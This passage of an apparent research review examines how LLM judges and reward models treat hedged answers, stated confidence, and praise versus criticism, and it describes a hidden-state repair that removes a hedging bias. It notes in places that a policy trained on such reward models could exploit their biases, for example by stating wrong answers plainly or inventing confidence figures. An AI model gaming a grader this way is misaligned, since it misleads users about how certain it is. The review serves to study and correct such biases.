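In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between formats with four open judges. They had another model rewrite the losing answer of a pair in a more assertive tone without changing its facts. This reversed 35.5% of pairwise verdicts, but only 9.0% of the verdicts implied by scoring each answer separately from 1 to 7. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

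However, the 35.5% may have little to do with confidence. Rewriting the losing answer in denser, more academic language reversed 35.2% of pairwise verdicts, and making it more polite reversed 34.9%. Tripathi and colleagues had no neutral rewrite for comparison, so all three figures may reflect a general advantage for polished rewrites. The difference between the two formats holds under either explanation.

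Grading format alone can't explain why the results of EMBER and PolyJudge-Uncertain differ, because GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B penalised hedges heavily in EMBER's pointwise part. Access to a reference answer can't explain it alone either, because the judges had one in the pointwise parts of both benchmarks. A reference answer may matter more in pairwise grading, where only PolyJudge-Uncertain supplied one. The writer's doubts add nothing if a judge can already tell whether the answer is correct, but a judge that can't tell may treat "I'm not sure" as a clue that the answer is wrong. That inference would often be sensible in ordinary text, but it misleads the judge in EMBER because the researchers added hedges regardless of whether the answers were correct.

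The hedges also differ. PolyJudge-Uncertain uses expressions that leave the writer committed to an answer, whereas EMBER's hedges include "I cannot provide a definitive answer" (10.3% of the total), "seems unlikely" (6.7%) and "I don't know" (4.4%). Someone who writes "I don't know, but it's Paris" has arguably declined to answer, and "seems unlikely" can deny the claim it accompanies. A judge that rejects such answers may therefore be penalising a non-answer or a denial rather than mild doubt. EMBER's results average over all its hedges, so they don't show how much of the penalty comes from these three.

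The choice of judge could account for much of the rest. On the same correct answers from GPT-4, the penalty ranged from 3 to 47 points across EMBER's judges, which did not include GPT-4o-mini. PolyJudge-Uncertain's questions are also so easy for its judge that a modest penalty might never change a verdict. Running one judge on both benchmarks and swapping their sets of hedges would separate these explanations. Neither paper does this, so the relative importance of the explanations is unknown.

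### Whether preferring the plain answer is a bias

The preference looks like a bias, because the judge was asked which answer was more correct, and "The capital is Paris" and "I think the capital is Paris" name the same city. The judge could have declared a tie, as it did 1,134 times when both answers were wrong. If hedging is irrelevant to correctness, a judge whose verdicts depend on it is biased in the sense defined earlier.

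Datta and Baitalik are more cautious, describing the preference as specific to this task and procedure, not as evidence that judges dislike hedging in general. A short factual question calls for a short factual answer, so the plain version may match the expected format better. They had no human raters, so it is unknown how often people would have called these pairs a tie.

People also act on hedges, which is a practical reason to prefer a plain correct answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI's contributions to a dialogue. Hedging only the wrong contributions lowered their acceptance from 59% to 34% and had no significant effect on acceptance of the correct ones. When hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the correct contributions that were hedged fell from 87%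 to 49%. A needless hedge can therefore lead someone to discard a right answer, and a judge of helpfulness could fairly take that into account.

But the same argument implies that a hedged wrong answer is better than a plain wrong one, because it gives the reader some warning. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, makes the comparison exact. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. Suppose that a plain answer expresses 95% confidence and "probably" expresses 70%:

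| | Plain (95%) | Hedged (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer correct | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Answer incorrect | 0.9025 | 0.49 |

A grader that followed this rule would prefer the plain answer when both answers are right, as GPT-4o-mini did. When both are wrong, it would prefer the hedged answer by a much wider margin. GPT-4o-mini usually called pairs of wrong answers a tie, and in the rest it favoured the plain answer by 116 to 30.

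A scoring rule encourages writers to admit doubt only if it both rewards confidence when they are right and penalizes it when they are wrong. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a writer who is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.27 from the plain answer and 0.21 from the hedged one, so hedging is the better choice. Under GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the plain version wins when the writer is right and loses almost nothing when the writer is wrong, so the writer does best never to hedge, whatever their confidence.

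Each verdict for a plain correct answer is thus defensible, at least if the task is to pick the more useful answer. The overall pattern is harder to defend, because the judges reward confidence when an answer is right but don't penalise it when an answer is wrong.

### Judges that reason first

No published study seems to have tested the large reasoning models that now serve as judges on matched plain and hedged answers. The closest evidence comes from older or smaller models, and it is mixed. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B write out its reasoning before each verdict. In pairwise grading, this reduced the penalty for hedging the correct answer from 16.5 points to 7.7. In pointwise grading of GPT-4's correct answers, it raised the penalty from 3.0 points to 13.6. The judge may have reasoned about whether a hedged answer counts as an answer, but the results don't show whether it did.

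The researchers also added a sentence warning the judge that markers in the answer "may be deceiving". The penalty fell only slightly in pairwise grading, to 14.2 points, and rose to 4.3 points in pointwise grading. This may be partly because they told the judge to distrust the markers without saying that a hedged answer can be correct.

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports more favourable results for reasoning in general. When the researchers lengthened wrong answers, a 4-billion-parameter judge gave consistent verdicts 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without. Reasoning also helped against several other distractions, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer. Hedging was not among these distractions, so the benefit may not extend to it.

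How judges are asked to reason may also matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave five judge models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of equivalent summaries and made one summary in each pair more assertive. When the judges were simply asked which summary was better, the assertive version's share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. When they were asked to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, it rose by 8 to 14 points. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges give assertive summaries undeserved credit on criteria such as fluency.

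A stricter procedure almost removed the effect, cutting the shift to at most 2 points. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the text, and could not change them afterwards. It then scored both summaries from those notes alone. The procedure brings pairwise grading closer to pointwise grading, since each summary receives its own scores before the judge compares them. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences between procedures are uncertain.

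### Hedging and calibration in recent judges

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied newer judges, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and several Qwen 3.5 models, on 50,013 pairs of ordinary responses. They asked 21 judges which response was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes. They then estimated how strongly each attribute predicted a judge's overall choice, on a scale where the average attribute has an importance of 1.

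Calibration, or how well a response's confidence matches what it can support, had an importance of 1.94 and ranked seventh. Hedging had an importance of 0.57 and ranked 70th, just ahead of the expression of uncertainty. These figures ignore whether an attribute helps or hurts, so a low figure means a weak influence rather than positive and negative effects cancelling out. In a separate analysis of 19 of the judges, calibration was the strongest positive influence for six.

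The high importance of calibration is encouraging, because a good judge should care whether confidence is justified, not how many hedges there are. But when two judges preferred different responses overall, they agreed about which was better calibrated only 62% of the time, compared with 89% for hedging. Some judges may call whichever response they prefer well calibrated, in which case the importance of calibration is weak evidence of how they treat doubt.

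These results also don't rule out that plain wording acts as a tie-breaker. The responses in Cao and colleagues' pairs differ in many ways at once, so larger differences could easily obscure a slight preference for plain wording. And because the method estimates each attribute's influence with the others held fixed, it could assign part of a penalty for hedging to attributes such as confidence and directness.

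### Rubrics that reward or penalise hedges

A developer can also tell the judge how to score hedges, and existing rubrics give opposite instructions. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a judge to score how open a reply is to the other person's view, with 0 to 4 points awarded for hedging. Phrases such as "I think" and "it depends" earn credit, while "empty filler with no real limit on certainty" should not. The safety rubrics in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* treat hedging as a fault, because a reply to a harmful request should refuse clearly. Those rubrics raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on safety comparisons from 84% to 95%, a larger gain than reasoning produced, but they also covered things other than hedging.

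Each instruction suits its purpose, but neither has the judge check whether the doubt is justified. A rubric that gives points for "I think" would reward it equally on a correct answer, a wrong answer and a fact that nobody doubts. Scoring calibration requires knowing whether the claim is true, or at least how strong the evidence for it is. With a reference answer, a rubric could rank plain correct answers highest, followed by hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong ones, as the Brier score does. Without one, the judge has to rely on its own knowledge, and it may misread honest doubt on the questions where its own knowledge is uncertain.

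## Hedged answers before reward models

A model judge with a reference answer can check whether "I think it's 53" is right. A reward model usually has no reference answer, and its single score has to reflect both the answer and the hedge. Fein and colleagues measured how hedging affects the scores of five reward models, then tried to remove the effect without retraining them.

### How a reward model should rank hedged answers

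They begin by proposing the right order. Let $C$ be a correct answer, $I$ an incorrect one, and $+U$ an added expression of uncertainty. The scores should satisfy

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

The Brier score gives the same order. If the correct answer is 53, a plain 53 ranks first, followed by a hedged 53, a hedged 51 and a plain 51.

No fixed deduction for hedging, other than zero, can produce this order. Suppose a hedge always lowers the score by $h$ points. Keeping the plain 53 at or above the hedged 53 requires $h \ge 0$, while keeping the hedged 51 at or above the plain 51 requires $h \le 0$, so $h$ must be zero. A reward model can ignore hedges, since the ranking allows ties. Otherwise it has to lower the scores of hedged right answers and raise those of hedged wrong ones, which requires some ability to tell which answers are right. Fein and colleagues therefore propose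 the ranking only for reward models with some ability at the task.

### What a hedge costs

The researchers hedged answers by replacing "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Three of the five reward models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, each built on a different language model. The fourth is from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

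The roughly 27,000 test questions came from four datasets: PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers), BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks), GSM8K-MC (grade-school mathematics) and MMLU (57 academic subjects).

The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above a plain wrong one, averaged over the four datasets. Fein and colleagues report the penalties directly, but the figures for plain answers come from adding each penalty to the average for hedged answers.

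| Reward model | Correct answer plain | Correct answer hedged | Penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 40.1% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 58.7% | 28.1% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76.2% | 53.1% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74.7% | 52.1% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 72.8% | 45.7% | 27.1 |

The average penalty is 22.6 points. DeBERTa has the smallest penalty, but its accuracy was near chance even on plain answers, so the proposed ranking hardly applies to it.

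On grade-school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one in only 26.5% of cases, so a policy would usually have received a higher reward for stating a wrong number plainly than for hedging the right one. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher just 0.7% of the time. Skywork-Llama-8B is the most accurate of the five reward models on RewardBench2, a general benchmark, with a score of 89.4%.

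AllenAI-Llama-8B came much closer to the proposed ranking on PlausibleQA, where it scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 62.6% of the time, compared with 8.3% for Skywork-Llama-8B. Both models are built on Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference probably comes from their preference data or training. But in mathematics, AllenAI-Llama-8B did so only 5.6% of the time. Its training may have rewarded hedging about obscure facts but not about mathematics.

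### Removing the direction for hedging

The repair works on the hidden state at the last token, which the scoring layer turns into a score. Fein and colleagues first collected these hidden states for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, using 500 questions from each dataset (1,172 for BigBench) that they kept out of the test. They averaged the hidden states in each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

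$$p = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar{h}_{\text{plain}}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{\text{hedged}} - \bar{h}_{\text{plain}} \rVert}$$

The vector $p$ is the direction in which hedging moves the hidden state on average. For each new response, they then measured how far its hidden state $h$ extends along $p$ and subtracted that part before scoring:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha \, (p^\top h) \, p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is 1 in the hedging tests, which removes the whole component.

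A made-up example with two-number hidden states shows why this can help. The first number tracks whether the answer seems right, and the second tracks hedging. The scoring layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −4, then adds the results.

| Answer | Hidden state | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Correct, hedged | (0.9, 1) | −2.2 | 1.8 |
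| Wrong, hedged | (−0.9, 1) | −5.8 | −1.8 |
| Wrong, plain | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2 |

The hedged average is (0, 1) and the plain average is (0, 0), so $p$ is (0, 1) and the repair sets the second number to zero. Before the repair, the hedged correct answer scores below the plain wrong one. Afterwards, all four answers are in the proposed order, because hedging also moved the first number slightly towards zero, and the large deduction no longer outweighs this shift.

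If the scoring layer is linear, the repair multiplies the average score gap between hedged and plain answers by $1 - \alpha$, at least on the answers used to compute $p$. A strength of 1 removes the average gap, 0.5 halves it, and 1.5 reverses it at half the size. The repaired reward model scores wrong answers higher for expressing doubt only if the hidden states already contain something like the first number in the example, because the repair doesn't add that preference itself.

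The results fit this account. On grade-school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for the hedged correct answer over the plain wrong one rose from 26.5% to 68.1%. The average penalty fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points across the five models.

After the repair, the models' preferences also reflected some of their own knowledge. Fein and colleagues compared plain and hedged versions of the correct answer, separating questions where the reward model ranked the answers correctly from those where it did not. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the plain version 98.8% of the time when its ranking was correct and 87.2% when it was wrong. After the repair, these figures were 74.3% and 23.1%, so it mostly preferred plain versions of answers it rated highly and hedged versions of answers it rated poorly. The difference was much smaller in mathematics, at 59.9% and 50.8%.

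A separate test suggests that one direction in a reward model's hidden states contains most of the information about this hedge. Given the hidden states of a hedged and a plain answer, a simple classifier identified the hedged one 81% to 100% of the time, depending on the reward model. After the researchers removed the direction that the classifier had used, a new classifier was right only 52% to 56% of the time.

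### What an unchanged benchmark score shows

Fein and colleagues reran RewardBench2 to check whether the repair had damaged the rest of the reward model. They report an average accuracy of 70.1% both before and after, but averaging their figures for individual models gives 69.8% afterwards, because DeBERTa lost 2.2 points. No other model changed by more than 0.6 points.

They also looked at the 257 cases in which the repair changed which response a reward model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in each response from 1 to 10. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The repair therefore has some effect on ordinary responses, but the shift is less than one point.

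Benchmark accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but RLHF also depends on how much higher. In one Skywork model, the repair reduced the average gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 points to 5.2. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on training as dividing the drift penalty $\beta$ by that constant. Shrinking the rewards to about a quarter would therefore act roughly like quadrupling $\beta$, and the policy would change less. A developer could correct for this by rescaling the scores, but the benchmark would not show that rescaling was needed.

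Lamparth and colleagues also prove a more general limit of testing repairs on a fixed set of responses. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The repair has identical results on the fixed set in all four cases but different consequences in training. In one it succeeds, and in another the policy exploits a different bias instead. Even a benchmark with perfectly accurate quality scores could not distinguish the cases, because training produces responses that the benchmark doesn't contain. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired scores, so it is unknown whether removing the hedging direction would make a chatbot more honest about its uncertainty.

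### Stated confidence

In an earlier study, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a similar preference using numbers instead of phrases. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of chosen and rejected responses from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench2. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3, and the prompt explained the scale.

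When two copies of a response differed only in the line stating confidence, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with high confidence, whether the response was a chosen or a rejected one. When the researchers gave the rejected response high confidence and the chosen one low confidence, the models picked the rejected response much more often than before.

The two copies are almost the same length and neither contains a "but", so this comparison is cleaner than the one between "The answer is" and the longer hedge. However, the low confidence scores are extreme. "Confidence: 0" practically withdraws the answer, and a reader might reasonably mark it down for that.

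Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One continues training the reward model on these copies, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how RLHF uses its scores. It removes the confidence line, obtains a score $\hat{r}$ for the rest of the response, and compares that with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent scores. The policy then receives

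$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5) = \bar{r} + 2s(\hat{r} - \bar{r})$$

where $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The simplified form on the right shows that confidence works like the stake in a bet that the response is better than average. Suppose that the average is 0.8 and that one response scores 1.2 and another 0.4:

| Response | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
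| Above average (1.2) | 1.52 | 0.96 |
| Below average (0.4) | 0.08 | 0.64 |

From highest to lowest, these rewards follow the ranking that Fein and colleagues later proposed, with "above average" standing in for "correct".

The bet's flaw, which the Brier score avoids, is that a policy that is 70% sure is never best off stating 70%. The reward is linear in $s$, so a policy that expects to beat the average gets the most reward by claiming complete confidence, and one that expects to fall short gets the most by claiming none.

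The method still improved calibration in practice. Leng and colleagues measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, for a Llama 3 model that answered directly. The gap was 0.22 after RLHF with ordinary rewards and some prompts that asked for a confidence score. It was 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted rewards, while accuracy stayed at about 77%.

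Fein and colleagues tested their repair on a simpler version of the confidence line, with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". For each question, they recorded whether the reward model scored the correct answer highest and which label scored highest on that answer. If the label scores reflect the reward model's ability to identify the correct answer, the two should be correlated. The repair removed the directions associated with the three labels, at different strengths.

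| Reward model | No repair | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for both Llama-based models. The Llama-based models had started with the highest correlations, and Fein and colleagues suggest that these models' preferences between labels already contained real information about correctness, which the repair removed along with the bias. At a strength of 1.5, almost no correlation remained in any model. Overcorrection may explain this, since if a reward model always prefers "low", its preference is as uninformative about correctness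 as always preferring "high".

No single strength suits every reward model, so a developer would need questions with known answers to choose one.

### When a hedge is evidence of error

The proposed ranking assumes that the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, a hedge may be one of the few available signs of whether an answer is right.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how well hedging signals a wrong answer. They asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models were free to hedge or not. When they attempted an answer, they were wrong 64.0% of the time if they hedged and 40.2% if they didn't. Hedges were fairly rare, and 75.3% of the wrong answers contained none.

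The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right, and only one of them is hedged. If each answer's wording depends only on whether it is right, the hedge divides that answer's odds of being the right one by

$$\frac{0.247}{0.111} \times \frac{0.889}{0.753} \approx 2.6$$

A grader that had been 90% sure of the hedged answer should still be 77% sure of it, but one that had been less than about 72% sure should switch to the plain answer. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the four more capable reward models ranked plain answers correctly only 59% to 76% of the time, so some of their reversals could be reasonable guesses.

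This reasoning conflicts with the proposed ranking. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that one is preferred to the other. If annotators always chose the correct answer, dividing the odds by 2.6 would subtract about 0.97 from the hedged answer's score. This fixed deduction would put a hedged wrong answer below a plain wrong one. A reward model could therefore learn to penalize hedges from perfectly accurate labels, because hedged answers are more often wrong.

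A deduction for hedging makes sense if the score is used to guess which answer is correct, but not if it is used to encourage honest confidence, even when the grader doesn't know the answer. Suppose again that a plain answer expresses 95% confidence and a hedged one 70%. With the error rates that Sadi and colleagues found, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.35 for hedged answers and 0.36 for plain ones, so hedged answers score slightly better even though they are wrong more often.

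Fein and colleagues hedged right and wrong answers alike, so, as in EMBER, hedging didn't indicate whether an answer was right. Their results can't show whether the reward models penalize hedging itself or have learned that it often accompanies mistakes. Researchers could test this by training two reward models on data that differ only in whether hedged answers are wrong more often than plain ones. If the penalty disappeared when hedging and error were unrelated, the original reward models were probably treating hedges as a sign of error.

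### One phrase and other expressions of doubt

All of the hedging results above depend on one opening phrase, and some of the penalty could be for its extra length.

A separate test by Fein and colleagues suggests that length is unlikely to explain the hedging penalty for most of the models. They had a language model rewrite correct solutions to school mathematics problems at nearly three times the length, about the same proportion by which the hedge lengthens a very short answer. This lowered Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with its average hedging penalty of 27.1. DeBERTa strongly favoured the longer solutions, with accuracy rising from 49.5% to 83.7%, but still penalized hedges. AllenAI-Llama-8B is the exception, because the extra length lowered its accuracy by 25 points, slightly more than hedging did. A better control would be a confident opening as long as the hedge,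 such as "I've checked this carefully, and I know the answer is".

The phrase is also a fairly strong and conspicuous hedge. It combines an admission of doubt with "I think", and few people would write it before the answer to a simple sum. A reward model might score "probably" or "about 53" quite differently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) instead collected hedges by telling models to hedge in their own words, extracting the expressions and merging those that were essentially the same. Testing reward models on such a collection would show whether the penalty, and the direction that Fein and colleagues removed, extend beyond their template.

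Some expressions of uncertainty may even raise the score. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe what a reward model appears to reward. To check a description, they added the described behaviour to the lower-scoring of two responses and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The description passed if the first response's score rose and the second's fell.

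They applied this method to 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, a reward model that Fein and colleagues did not test. They kept only descriptions that passed both edits and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with human raters. From these they identified six ways a response might gain reward without being better. One is "assertive decisiveness", as when "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes "You should expect around 70% accuracy". Another is "credibility through quantified uncertainty", as when the same sentence gains the words "with roughly 80–90% confidence".

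The same reward model may therefore favour both firm wording and a precise statement of doubt. These preferences are compatible if it rewards text that sounds expert. "I'm not entirely sure" makes the writer sound less reliable, while "80–90% confidence" suggests a calculation. That figure is also high, so rewarding it fits the preference for high stated confidence that Leng and colleagues found.

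The evidence for this is weaker than for the hedging penalty. He et al. don't report how much quantified uncertainty changed the score or how many of the 50 pairs showed it. A broader analysis of 100 pairs found that RM-Mistral-7B favours responses that mention uncertainty, missing information or false premises before giving a definite answer. That pattern mixes hedging with useful corrections, so the higher scores may come from the corrections.

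Rewarding a confidence range is a mistake only if the range is unfounded. In the example, the prompt gives the expected accuracy and its variation between runs, but nothing that supports "80–90% confidence". A reward model that scores unsupported figures higher could train a policy to invent them.

He and colleagues' remedy could create the opposite problem. They added the unwanted patterns to rejected responses and retrained the reward model on a mix of these altered pairs and ordinary preference data. RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy on a benchmark of such patterns rose from 70.2% to 78.7%, compared with 76.2% after training on the same amount of ordinary data alone. But in the altered pairs, the pattern appears in every rejected response and no chosen one. For quantified uncertainty, this could teach a reward model to mark down every confidence range, including those the evidence supports. The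 published scores combine many patterns, so they don't show whether this happened.

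## Whether graders weigh criticism more than praise

Unfavourable information often affects a person's overall judgement more than equally strong favourable information, which psychologists call negativity bias. A grader with this bias would give a low score to a proof described with equal amounts of praise and criticism.

Some evidence suggests that language models weigh criticism more than praise, and some suggests the opposite. Most of it comes from tasks other than grading mixed evaluations. Several results that look like a preference for praise or criticism have another cause.

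### Equal strength and a neutral baseline

To measure the bias, a researcher needs scores for three versions of a text: one with a neutral statement ($b$), one with praise ($p$) and one with an equally strong criticism ($n$). Criticism counts for more if

$$\frac{b - n}{p - b} > 1$$

Suppose a grader gives "The proof is two pages long" a 6, "The proof is elegant" a 7 and "The proof is clumsy" a 4. Criticism lowers the score by two points and praise raises it by one, so the ratio is 2. Without the neutral version, the researcher would know only that the scores for praise and criticism are three points apart.

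It is hard to establish that two statements of praise and criticism are equally strong. If people match them by how much each one changes their opinion, their own negativity bias affects the matching, and a grader that shares the bias will look unbiased. Matching them by quantity is safer, as in "caught two more errors than average" and "caught two fewer errors than average". The scale can also affect the comparison, because a judge that gives most proofs an 8 out of 10 can take off more points than it can add.

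Giving criticism more weight can also be correct when judging how good a proof is, if praise is routine. Suppose that praise appears in 80% of reviews of good proofs and 60% of reviews of bad ones, while criticism appears in 20% and 60% respectively. Praise then multiplies the odds that a proof is good by about 1.3, while criticism divides them by 3.

General harshness or leniency differs from giving criticism more weight than praise, since it can move all three scores together. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that language models rated papers higher than human reviewers did. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that Gemini was generally more generous than people, while the OpenAI and Claude models were harsher mainly on papers accepted for talks. Neither result shows how much weight a model gives each strength or weakness.

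Real reviews are a poor test because they are rarely balanced. In 804 human reviews, *PRAIB* (2026) counted an average of 5.58 weaknesses and 3.74 strengths. Even a grader that gave every point equal weight would reach an unfavourable verdict on the average review.

### One-word answers

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested how reward models score favourable and unfavourable words. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

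The researchers compared the scores with published ratings of how favourable each word is, on a scale from −5 to +5. Favourable words scored higher, as they should for this question. In eight of the ten models, a one-point increase in rating also raised the score more among favourable words than among unfavourable ones. With "best" instead of "greatest", nine models showed this pattern.

When the question asked for the worst thing ever, unfavourable words scored higher and the slope was steeper among them on average, though only five of the ten models showed this clearly. Reward models seem to be most sensitive to differences among words that could be good answers, whereas a simple negativity bias would make them more sensitive to unfavourable words whatever the question.

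Christian and colleagues compare this with a known effect in people. People choosing between a holiday with many attractions and many drawbacks and one with few of either tend to pick the first, whether they are asked which they prefer or which to cancel. The question seems to determine whether the attractions or the drawbacks count for more. A model judge might likewise weigh praise more when asked which response is better and criticism more when asked which is worse, but this experiment did not test that.

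The researchers fitted the slopes for favourable and unfavourable words separately, so comparing them would miss a gap between the two groups' scores and can't rule out a negativity bias. Suppose a neutral word scores 0, favourable words gain 0.5 for each point on the scale, and unfavourable words all score about −8. The slope is steeper among favourable words, yet any unfavourable word lowers the score far more than the best favourable word raises it.

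Single words are also a limited stand-in for criticism. A word such as "love" answers the question rather than judging something, and it can't combine a merit with a flaw. Some of the lowest scores had nothing to do with valence, since most of the lowest-scoring tokens in one 3-billion-parameter reward model were fragments of computer code.

### Equal gains and losses

Positive and negative outcomes are easier to match in strength when they are sums of money, because a £10 loss is the same size as a £10 gain and zero is a natural baseline. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models to rate how winning or losing various sums would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy).

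When the models rated one outcome at a time, eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at almost the maximum of +50, but equal losses at only about −26. People in a similar experiment rated gains and losses about equally.

When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the difference disappeared for GPT-5-nano and reversed slightly for Kimi K2.5. When the nine models chose between a gamble and a sure amount, losses counted between 0.88 and 1.59 times as much as equal gains, compared with about 2.25 in a standard estimate for people. If graders behave similarly, pointwise grading could give praise too much weight, while pairwise grading would treat praise and criticism more evenly.

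Rating outcomes separately also made the models insensitive to size. Marks and Vollberg described the ratings with the curve

$$\text{rating} = \beta x^{\rho}$$

where $x$ is the amount. For gains, a base model with no chat training had an average $\beta$ of 36.9 and a $\rho$ of about 0.07. This gives a rating of about 37 for winning £1 and 44 for winning £12. A grader with a similar curve would treat a small flaw almost like a serious one, which could matter more than any difference between praise and criticism.

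The base model also rated gains as more intense than losses, so chat training is probably not the only cause. But all the models rated imagined feelings about money, which is a different task from scoring a proof from a reviewer's comments.

### Reviews that should not affect the choice

Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, tested how models respond to praise and criticism that should not affect their choices. They asked five open models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Each of the 24 tasks had one correct answer and one inferior product, which either failed a requirement or cost more.

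Before the task, the model received three short reviews of one of the products, about things outside the shopper's requirements, such as packaging or the tone of customer service. In one task, a charger supplied 60 watts when the shopper needed at least 65, and its reviews praised the box, the labels and a courteous reply from the company.

The table shows how the reviews changed the probability of choosing the inferior product, in percentage points, compared with no reviews.

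| Reviewed product | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Best product | +0.15 | +2.40 |
| Inferior product | +19.24 | +17.10 |

Praising the inferior product had eight times the effect of criticising the best one, but most of the effect came from which product the reviews mentioned. Criticising the inferior product helped it nearly as much as praising it did, so the eightfold difference doesn't show that praise counts for far more than criticism.

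The remaining effect of valence is small and impossible to divide between praise and criticism. Suppose that any review of the inferior product raises its chances by $M$ points, that praise adds another $P$ and that criticism subtracts $C$. Then

$$M + P = 19.24 \qquad M - C = 17.10 \qquad P + C = 2.14$$

Either praise or criticism might account for all of the 2.14 points. A neutral review of the same product would have given $M$ and shown how much each contributed. The inferior product's probability also had little room to fall. It must have started below 11%, because criticism of the best product and praise of the inferior one, averaged together, added 10.8 points and more than doubled it.

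Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a fair comparison. Eight models read a report about other workplaces and then made everyday decisions, such as whether to try a new way of folding greeting cards on ten sets before using it on all eighty. In one version of the report, new procedures had failed after a promising start, and in the other they had kept working.

On average, bad reports lowered the rate of less cautious choices by 24.6 points and good reports raised it by 25.3. But two of the eight models responded clearly more to bad reports, and four responded clearly more to good ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate changed by 50 points after bad reports and 17 after good ones, Gemma 4's by 0 and 19, and Claude Opus 4.7's by 40 and 42.

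This result counts against a negativity bias common to all language models, but a particular model could still have one. The good and bad reports were closely parallel, though nobody checked that they were equally strong. The baseline also used no report instead of a neutral one, and reading any report might change a decision.

### A preference for answering "no"

Some evidence suggests that graders weigh criticism more than praise. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, such as whether a piece of code was ready to use. Each model judged an item either alone or after a conversation in which 90% of the earlier verdicts were the same. Conversations with mostly "no" verdicts shifted the next verdict about 1.5 times as much as those with mostly "yes" verdicts. Even conversations with equal numbers of each moved the models towards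 "no".

The average shift was only about five percentage points, and the signs of the reported scores conflict with the paper's definition, so the direction of the shift needs confirming. Also, verdicts on other items influenced the models, whereas a mixed evaluation contains favourable and unfavourable points about one item.

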